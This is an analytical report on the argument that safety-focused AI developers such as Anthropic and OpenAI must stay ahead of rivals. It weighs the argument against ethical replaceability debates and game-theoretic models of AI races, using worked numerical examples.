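# The argument that a safety-minded AI developer must not lose its lead to rivals

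## The claim and what it would have to show

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence often argue that they should not be much more careful than their competitors. According to this argument, which this report calls the leadership claim, if a safety-minded developer slows down or goes without new capital, a less careful rival takes the lead and the world becomes less safe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a plain version in its policy on catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do the safety research that they do now. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it thinks it likely enough to prepare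 for.

Developers have used the claim in four ways. Anthropic uses it to justify building AI at all. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the company's existence "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. Anthropic has also used the claim to justify withdrawing a promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026 and gave as its main reason that the level of risk depends on what all frontier developers do.

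OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a version of the claim at the end of 2024 to explain a change in its legal form. It wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it had "to raise more capital than we'd imagined" and that investors at this scale want conventional equity. The News International's *OpenAI announces restructuring plan to create public benefit corporation, raise capital* quotes OpenAI's accompanying reference to the hundreds of billions of dollars that other companies are investing. The safety half of the claim is only implicit. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as able as people across most work) benefits all of humanity, and it presents the money as necessary for that mission.

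The remaining use of the argument is to support slowing down together, since the worry about rivals that excuses one company from slowing alone is also a reason for all of them to slow at the same time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, asked for common limits and argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

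### Some terms

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A developer's lead is the gap between its best model and the next developer's, measured in months or in points on an index. Building a frontier model begins with pretraining, the long and costly stage in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Further training shapes its behaviour and skills. A developer can slow down at any stage, delay a release, or hold back its internal use of the finished model. A slowdown is unilateral if rivals remain free to continue, and coordinated if several developers or states limit their pace under common terms.

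A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will have in place at each level of AI capability. Holden Karnofsky and the evaluation group METR developed the idea in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that they hoped a company would work hard to have safeguards ready once it had said a model was unsafe to train without them, if only because falling short would be embarrassing. On this view, the promise did some good even if it was not strictly binding.

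Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. It matters to the leadership claim because it changes how much progress a developer can make in a month. Anthropic counts the rate of progress as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. At that rate, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a twelve-month lead used to, and a six-month delay means correspondingly more lost progress.

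"Restructuring" has two senses. Restructuring for capital means changing a developer's legal form or ownership so that it can raise more money. OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. Restructuring for safety means moving staff, computing power and decision rights from building capability to safety and security. Anthropic did some of this in late 2026. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, began moving more than 100 others, and put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). The two kinds of restructuring can conflict, since new shareholders may not want their money to fund a delay.

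### Six conditions

The claim sounds like a single fact about competition. It is really a conjunction of premises, and any one of them can fail while the others hold:

1. The developer has a lead, and the step in question would lose it.
2. The developer that would take the lead is less careful.
3. Being ahead lowers the total risk, by a route that someone can name.
4. The effort to stay ahead does not speed rivals up, or wear down the developer's own caution, by more than it gains.
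5. No milder means would do.
6. Outsiders can check the claim, and there is a point at which it stops excusing further work.

The argument from a lead has force only when the lead is worth having and the cautious step would use it up. It doesn't apply to a developer that has no lead, or to one whose lead is long enough to outlast the delay. Anthropic's policy likewise ties a commitment to delay to the company's lead. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could automate AI research), it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in that position. The argument's force also depends on how much of the lead the step would use, since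 six weeks is most of a two-month lead but less than a fifth of an eight-month one.

A developer's carefulness should be compared with that of whoever would actually take over, not the worst developer imaginable. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, tried this comparison when explaining why he was joining the company. He pictured the AI landscape with and without Anthropic and felt worse about the second, though he was less sure than he would like to be that the company does net good. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders have broken or quietly walked back safety commitments, and concludes that employees should treat the company more like a normal developer racing for capability. If that were right, the second condition would fail for the company that relies on it most.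 Whatever the facts about Anthropic, two developers cannot each be more careful than the other, so if both make the claim about each other, at least one is mistaken.

Being ahead could reduce risk by giving a developer time for safety work, access to the strongest models for research, influence on policy, and the chance to set an example for others. Time helps only if the leader does at some point use its lead for safety work, and does so when that work is useful. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the day, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Access matters because some problems show up only in the strongest models. Anthropic has offered evidence for influence and example. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted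 broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require something of the kind. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence, and even if accurate, it supports being one of the frontier developers rather than being first among them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) grants that the good example he calls a "race to the top" still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading.

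He concedes in the same essay that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to set a good example, Anthropic induces others to copy both the example and the racing. Mowshowitz thinks the example is woefully inadequate, so he considers this a bad trade. Someone who rates the example higher could agree that others copy both and still favour the strategy. The damage to a developer's own caution is harder to observe. Carlsmith, replying to a reader who objected to his taking equity, acknowledged that staff who hold shares lose money when the company decides in favour of safety, and could lose a great deal if it dropped out of the race. The company's leaders, who have the most say in such decisions, also hold the most shares.

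A developer has many options between full speed and a halt, though talk of losing the lead tends to present only those two. It can delay one training run, limit who may use a model, or copy a rival's better safeguard where the burden is small. Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to do the last of these, though without necessarily delaying anything. It is also testing a rule that bars the use of a new frontier model in capability research for 14 days after training, while still letting safety staff use it. Each of these measures slows a developer somewhat. A developer that defends going on without any of them would have to show that even the small delay would lose it the lead.

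The claim is also hard for outsiders to check, because they see neither a company's unreleased models nor most of its reasoning about risk. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he proposed pacing it. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Amodei's answer is to use embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who check a developer's safety practice from within. Anthropic has begun to work with some. They could establish how careful Anthropic is, but they would need the same access to the next developer to show that it is less careful.

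The claim also needs a stopping point. There will nearly always be some rival, so without a stopping point the claim would excuse every further step. Amodei writes that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but only the company's own change of mind can trigger that stop. Speaking for himself in an interview that a commenter quotes under Carlsmith's post, Karnofsky declined to name a level of capability at which he would halt. He said he would want no part in an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody knew what the AI wanted, he would ask whether announcing a pause would lead to regulation and to other developers pausing too, or only to ridicule while the others carried on.

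Restructuring to raise capital has to meet two further conditions. The developer must have been unable to raise enough money under the old structure, and the change must preserve the powers that keep the developer careful. OpenAI argued that its change was necessary because of what investors prefer, but those preferences are negotiable. When the change closed, board chair Bret Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that it "gives us the ability to keep pushing the frontier of AI". Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, a review by critics of the original plan, found that OpenAI's nonprofit must approve decisions on safety and security and can stop a model's release. The critics thought that how OpenAI used the new structure might matter more than the legal outcome. The power to stop a release gives no protection if the people who hold it always accept the leadership claim.

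How many of these six conditions must hold depends on how a developer uses the claim. If it cites rivals as its reason to continue at full speed, it needs all six. If it asks for shared limits, it needs to show only that slowing down alone would fail or would sacrifice too much. But that request does not justify continuing at full speed in the meantime, and the developer should still explain why it cannot take less burdensome steps on its own.

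### A worked comparison

A small sum makes the dependence on rivals visible. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a careful developer and one rival are both trying to build an AI so powerful that a careless version could cause a catastrophe, and suppose that only the first to arrive matters. Let *p* be the chance that the careful developer arrives first, *a* the risk of catastrophe if it does, and *b* the risk if the rival does. Then

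total risk = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If the careful developer works at full speed, it has an even chance of arriving first. The risk is 10% if it arrives first and 20% if the rival does, so the total risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%. The other rows show what might happen if the careful developer slows down.

| Invented case | Chance of arriving first | Risk if it does | Risk if the rival does | Total risk |
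|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Slower, rival unchanged | 30% | 4% | 20% | 15.2% |
| Slower, rival less pressed and more careful | 30% | 4% | 18% | 13.8% |
| Slower, rival more reckless | 30% | 4% | 22% | 16.6% |
| Slower, without losing ground | 50% | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| Slightly slower | 45% | 7% | 20% | 14.15% |

If the rival's behavior doesn't change, slowing cuts the careful developer's own risk by more than half but still makes the overall result slightly worse. If the rival, under less pressure, takes a little more care and its risk falls to 18%, slowing is clearly better. The break-even point is 19.7%, so a fall of about a third of a percentage point in the rival's risk is enough to reverse the result. Nobody can estimate such risks that precisely. Whether the rival becomes more or less careful therefore matters more than any single figure in the table,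 and the leadership claim usually omits this because it treats the rival's conduct as fixed.

The table also shows what happens when some of the other conditions fail. If the developer slows down and keeps its lead, the total risk drops to 12%. A mild slowdown that gives up only a little of the lead is less risky than either full speed or the larger slowdown. And if the rival is just as careful, with a 10% risk, then going fast carries a 10% risk and slowing 8.2%, so there is no longer a reason to go fast.

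### "Someone else would do it"

Some people would reject the whole calculation. They say that a wrong act does not become right because someone else would do it if you did not. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined the excuse that someone else would do it anyway in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He thought most of us are not inclined to take this excuse very seriously when we look at the cases in which people offer it. But it is very hard to fault, especially for anyone who holds that moral decisions should depend mainly or wholly on their consequences.

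Glover took the consequentialist side. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on the paper, he held that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong, but that people think their acts make no difference far more often than is true. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits descend on a village at lunch. Each villager has a plate of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No bandit noticeably harms any one villager, but the whole village goes hungry. Glover's principle of divisibility assigns each bandit his fraction of the harm, which comes to one lunch. A developer that adds a little to the pressure on every other developer is in a similar position. Glover also described spirals, in which an act that seems to have no effect leads others to act, as when a party loses voters because it has been losing voters. A developer's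 decision to stay in a race or leave it could influence others in the same way.

The leadership claim is stronger than the excuse Glover had in mind. A chemist who takes a job in a weapons laboratory because someone else would fill it claims only that refusing would change nothing, whereas a developer claims that refusing would make things worse. This is closer to Bernard Williams's case of Jim, who is told that a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless Jim shoots one of them. The developer's claim justifies more if it is true, but it also needs more evidence, because the developer must show both that a rival would certainly take its place and that the rival would do worse.

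The strict reply does not depend on evidence. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*, an essay on the arms trade, points out that almost anyone who took part in torture under a repressive regime could truthfully have said that someone else would have done it, and that this did not make the torture permissible. The act itself needs justifying. This reply has great force against torture but less against building an AI model, which on most views is not wrong in itself and is objectionable, if at all, because of the risk it puts on other people. If the objection is risk, it is hard to rule out asking how much risk there would be if the developer held back.

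Other replies accept the question but dispute the usual answer. Defenders of arms sales to oppressive governments say that the buyers would get weapons from somewhere anyway. James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument and replies that the sales often do leave the victims worse off than they would have been. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, found a flaw in simply comparing a person with their replacement. The replacement leaves another post empty, which someone else fills in turn, so the effect of the choice is the sum of the effects along the chain. If an AI developer withdrew, its researchers and investors would also go somewhere else, and a good part of the outcome would depend on where they went.

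The strongest objection here comes from Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. Many firms hire every qualified person they can find rather than fill a fixed number of posts, so a new recruit adds to the total and displaces nobody. The frontier of AI has no fixed number of places either. If both developers in the invented example build their systems regardless of who arrives first, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 28% if the careful developer goes at full speed (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) and 23.2% if it slows (1 − 0.96 × 0.8). Slowing then reduces the overall risk even if the rival changes nothing. The case for speed would hold only if the leader used its early arrival to make the second system safer, which is the third condition again.

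Carlsmith does not believe that the benefits of advanced AI justify the present risk of building superintelligence. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else might build it anyway. He thinks that anyone who relies on this justification has reason to want it to stop applying, and that Anthropic should be ready to support the right sort of effort to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely.

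### Four positions

People who want safety-minded developers to stay ahead argue that a less careful developer would otherwise take the lead. Anthropic's "calculated bet" and OpenAI's case for new capital both rely on this argument. Many Americans think China would take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a fear among US developers and policymakers that a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to Chinese developers, whose open-weight models (models with published parameters, which anyone can run) are closing the gap.

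Few people defend slowing down unilaterally as a general policy, but several defend it under certain conditions. Anthropic, for example, has pledged to delay while it has a clear lead, and its postponed pretraining run is a modest example in practice. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy, or to freely shared alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). He wishes he were more confident that the company would do this.

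The demand that developers slow down only together gained the most support in 2026. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow development. The signatories say "intense competitive pressure" prevents any single developer from slowing down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Amodei calls for coordination among democracies first, and with authoritarian states as far as possible. He combines parts of three positions: he wants Anthropic at the front, has slowed it a little unilaterally, and wants common limits for the rest.

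Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first and partly because he thinks safe AI is possible. Others want a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and strong public support for it. Carlsmith had not signed when a reader asked him about it. He wanted to think further about the condition of public support, but he favours the right kind of global prohibition. People who want a ban object to choosing between a total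 risk of 15% and one of 15.2%, since both figures are for a world in which somebody builds superintelligent AI.

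## What mathematical models of a race say about the leader

Whether a developer makes the world safer by keeping its lead depends partly on how its rivals would respond if it slowed down. Economists and philosophers have studied that response with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for every player. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if neither had.

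People who think an AI race is unavoidable often have this game in mind. If racing is a developer's best choice whether or not its rival races, a leader that slows down loses its lead and changes nothing else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe and dispute this reasoning in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and that people may overestimate what the winner gains. Formal models make these gains and losses explicit, so readers can see which of them a conclusion depends on.

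### How a lead buys safety

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome depends only on the winner's AI, which works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

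A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and write Δ for the leader's lead over the runner-up. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the runner-up to undercut it:

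1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ.
2. Winning in that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, because its AI works safely with that probability.
3. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*.
4. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as (1 − *e*) × *s* is at least *s* − Δ, which rearranges to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

So the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. Armstrong and his colleagues state the same result. With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses *s* = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. (The runner-up could win with a safety level of 0.2, which is worth 0.2 to it, but letting the leader win is worth just as much, half of 0.4.) With a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses *s* = 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

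This supports the leadership claim. A larger lead can let the leader take more precautions, and a shrinking lead leaves less room for them. But the leader gains this safety only by giving up some or all of its lead. In the first case its score is *c* − 0.4, the same as the runner-up's with a safety level of 0.2, so it has used its whole lead on precautions. A leader with a lead of 0.4 and a safety level of only 0.2 would win comfortably and run an 80% risk of disaster. A developer that cites this model in its own defence should therefore be able to show that its lead shrinks as it takes more precautions.

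The model also doesn't support the idea that the right developer must be in front. Its teams differ only in capability, and all have the same enmity and the same dislike of disaster. If the leader and the runner-up swapped places and the gap stayed the same, the risk would not change. But a developer in second place that races to catch up because it thinks itself more careful does change the risk. Closing the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 triples it, from 20% to 60%, and if the developer draws level, neither team takes any precautions. If the developer really is more careful, the model doesn't include the benefit of that, which would have to outweigh the added risk.

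In the formula, halving the enmity also raises safety as much as doubling the lead. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use this result to study a proposal that AI developers pledge part of any enormous future profits to good causes. If the winner has to give away much of the prize, losing the race hurts less. Suppose developers pledge half the prize and regard money spent on those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.625, of its previous level. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then choose a safety level of 0.64 instead of 0.4. Bova and his colleagues find that developers would gain from such a pledge in a wide range of cases, and most where the race is most dangerous, provided that it takes effect only once every competitor has signed.

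The teams in these models calculate perfectly, which no company does. Evolutionary race games drop that assumption and let firms copy whatever has worked for others. Bova and colleagues report that in games of this kind, by Han and co-authors, firms without policy incentives often ignore safety norms in the hope of beating their rivals. The danger does not come from excessive cleverness, then. Nor is there much comfort here for a developer that hopes to lead by example, since firms that copy success will copy caution only if the cautious firm does well. (Researchers have also had people and language models play such races.)

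### When teams know where they stand

Armstrong and his colleagues' most surprising result is about information. They compare three cases: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. Capabilities fall at random between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, skill counts for more than skipping precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

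| Two teams | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is more dangerous for each team to know only its own capability or for all teams to know everyone's depends on enmity and on µ. A team that knows nothing cannot tell whether it needs to cut corners, so it weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly greater danger if it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners. When all capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a rival just behind can take almost no safety precautions without losing its lead.

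More teams make close races more likely. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster under full information is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. News of a close rival is therefore dangerous in itself in this model, and the leadership claim consists largely of such news. A company that tells its staff and the public that others are right behind it may be correct and still lead everyone to take fewer precautions. Armstrong and his colleagues note that secrecy, the obvious remedy, can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

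### When a leader would stop and wait

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Each firm's capability rises at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* that is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk generally increases as the firm gets further above the threshold.

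Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β. Because the danger comes from capability that already exists, a firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh study two patterns of behaviour, one in which both firms race forever and one they call pacing. In pacing, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader advances to a distance of its choosing above the threshold and then waits until safety or its rival catches up. If the firms draw level without being too far above the threshold, both wait for the threshold to reach them and then move forward along it together.

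Which pattern can last depends on what the authors call the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make a perpetual race worth exactly what it is worth under the actual risks. If strategies depend only on the current capabilities and the threshold, there are three cases:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level on the threshold will not keep pacing forever.
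- From there up to (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, a firm can guarantee itself the profits of racing whatever its rival does, which exceed the profits of pacing, so no understanding between the firms would hold. Above 1, disaster is so likely that the leader gains from stopping briefly at the threshold, even against a rival that never slows down. "If we slow down, they won't" may then be true, but it is not a reason to go on, even for a firm that cares only about its own profits.

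The middle case is the hardest, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is at the threshold, with a capability of 0.2, and its rival is at 0.1. If the leader races, its expected profits are 0.3448 (relative to its starting rate of profit). If it slows down and the rival catches up and keeps racing, they are 0.3396. Slowing down lowers the leader's expected profits by 1.5%, so it keeps racing against a rival that always races.

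But if the rival also slows down once it has drawn level, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370, which is 7% more than racing. A leader that is unsure which kind of rival it faces should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival is cooperative is more than about 17%. This last calculation goes beyond the paper, which assumes that each firm knows the other's strategy, and the exact numbers mean little. Still, anyone who makes the leadership claim in these conditions is assuming something about how the rival would behave, and should say how sure they are of it.

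The leader also lets the follower catch up, which ends the race. Losing the lead is the harm to avoid according to the leadership claim, but it does no harm here because both firms have the same reasons to fear disaster. If the follower were reckless, letting it catch up might not work at all.

Waiting is worthwhile for the leader only if the threshold is near enough. When safety is far behind, the leader races forever, because a pause would sacrifice too much growth and still leave it exposed to the danger for a long time. A developer that plans to use its lead later, once the danger is plain, may by then be so far past the threshold that stopping no longer seems worthwhile. Faster progress in safety, a higher risk of disaster and greater patience all favour pacing. But where the risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains a possible equilibrium even when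 safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

Firms can also base their choices on the whole history of the race. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can then sustain permanent pacing by threatening to race forever if either departs from it, as long as the risk has a low enough ceiling and each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every stage. When risk is low and the preference for early profits is strong enough, even this threat fails, and firms that start level on the threshold race forever in every equilibrium.

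Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose a firm's rival sees its new models only when it deploys them, after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. In the middle range of risk, provided that the hazard never rises above the upper boundary, the firms keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers are as before, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.61, where one unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, it is only 0.09. At high enough risk the lag doesn't matter, because a firm would pace whatever its rival was hiding.

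### When self-interest favours a moratorium

States may have stronger reasons to race than firms do, since the loser could face political domination as well as lost profits. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask whether two states might still agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and if a pausing state wins, there is none. Because a state that pauses can still finish first, a pause in this model is a delay long enough to make the system safe rather than a permanent ban.

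The frontrunner has a capability advantage Δ. If both states make the same choice, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. This is a logistic contest: a small advantage improves the odds without settling the result, unless σ is close to zero. A state that races against a pausing rival gets a "race boost", which multiplies its odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ). At σ = 0.1 that is a factor of about 4.5.

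A safe win is worth 1 to a state. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 (second place is just as good) to 1 (second place is worth nothing). A catastrophe costs each state *C*, which can be far greater than 1. Roussel and his colleagues derive how large *C* must be before a state prefers to pause. Their formulas give the following minimum values:

| State | *C* at which it pauses if the rival pauses | *C* at which it pauses even if the rival races |
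|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level, smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Level, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Frontrunner with a lead of 0.2, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | any | 1.4 |
| Laggard in the same race | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When the rivals are level, as in the first row, both race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above 8.9 times, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so, so assurances and inspections could change the outcome without changing what either wants. The prisoner's dilemma leaves out this middle region.

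With a lead of 0.2 and *C* between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, as the leadership claim warns. The frontrunner's chance of winning drops from 88% to 62%. But the pause also lowers the chance of catastrophe, from 15% if both race to 5.7%, because the frontrunner still wins more often than not and now wins safely.

That result assumes that a racing laggard is no more dangerous than a racing frontrunner, which anyone making the leadership claim would reject. If the laggard can be more dangerous but the chances of winning stay the same, the frontrunner's pause raises the total risk only if the laggard's AI would carry a risk of more than about 51%, compared with 15% for the frontrunner's. For two evenly matched rivals, the threshold is about 24%. So the longer the lead, the more reckless the rival has to be to justify the leader continuing at full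 speed. A company can't consistently claim both that it has a long lead and that it has no room to slow down, unless it thinks its rival is extremely reckless.

Roussel and his colleagues argue that states increasingly see a loss of control as costly, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes for AI safety. They also say that competition still dominates. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and none of it gives *C* a value, so at best it shows which way *C* is moving. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence.

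### More developers, and their reasons to hurry

Even a careful developer adds to the competition at the frontier. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry as a whole puts more into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

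This counts against founding a safety-minded developer so that there is a good one at the frontier, though not decisively. In the same model, a cautious public project can help, because it offers a safer route to the technology and encourages private rivals to take more care. So can a firm that commits to slower development, if its rivals believe it will keep its word, since they should then slow down too.

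Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure what drives the hurry. The paper covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Delay gives safety research time to reduce the danger. Gan asks how much an extra month must cut the cumulative hazard before a developer will accept it. For *N* competing developers, this hurdle is

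*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ is how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning it. Under a common rule that binds everyone, the hurdle is only *r*.

In Gan's main case, with three developers, the competitive hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 arise because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule the hurdle is 0.25%, so a competing developer rejects many months of delay that the three would choose together. The competing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, whereas under a common rule they would take 69 months with a 6% chance.

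If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 12%, so removing the contest closes 91% of the gap. But if each developer first had to count all the danger it adds, removing the contest would close only 39% of it. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% when the danger at full speed is 25% rather than 75%. Gan took the main risk figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that competing developers would put half their computing power into capability research. A large part of the contest's apparent importance follows from that choice of κ.

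Gan also works out what happens if one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule and the other two choose their own pace. The others cut the share of computing power that they give to capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Gan emphasises that this reduction is small, about 27% of what a common rule would achieve, and for the same reason expects that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which does not limit speed, will not slow the race. For the leadership claim, it matters more that the total risk falls at all, which happens because every developer's system adds to the danger, whoever arrives first. The rivals' response is less certain, because with a smaller prize they would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

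### Assumptions that decide the result

All these models include a disaster that would hurt everyone, but it restrains the players in only some of them. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody, because a player faces the same loss whether it deploys or waits, so the loss cancels out when it decides when to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the leader determines how advanced the frontier is, so waiting makes its own survival more likely, and a larger risk does restrain it. A developer that says its slowdown would change nothing is in effect describing the first situation. That description fits one of many similar competitors better than a clear leader, which has more control over how far and how fast the frontier moves.

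A developer's willingness to slow down also depends on how much of a disaster's harm it counts as its own loss. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that disaster would destroy, and they note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to hold back. A company with a safety mission says it does care about that harm. If it does, it should be willing to slow down in some conditions where a profit-seeking firm would race, and models of profit-seeking firms understate how much restraint to expect from it.

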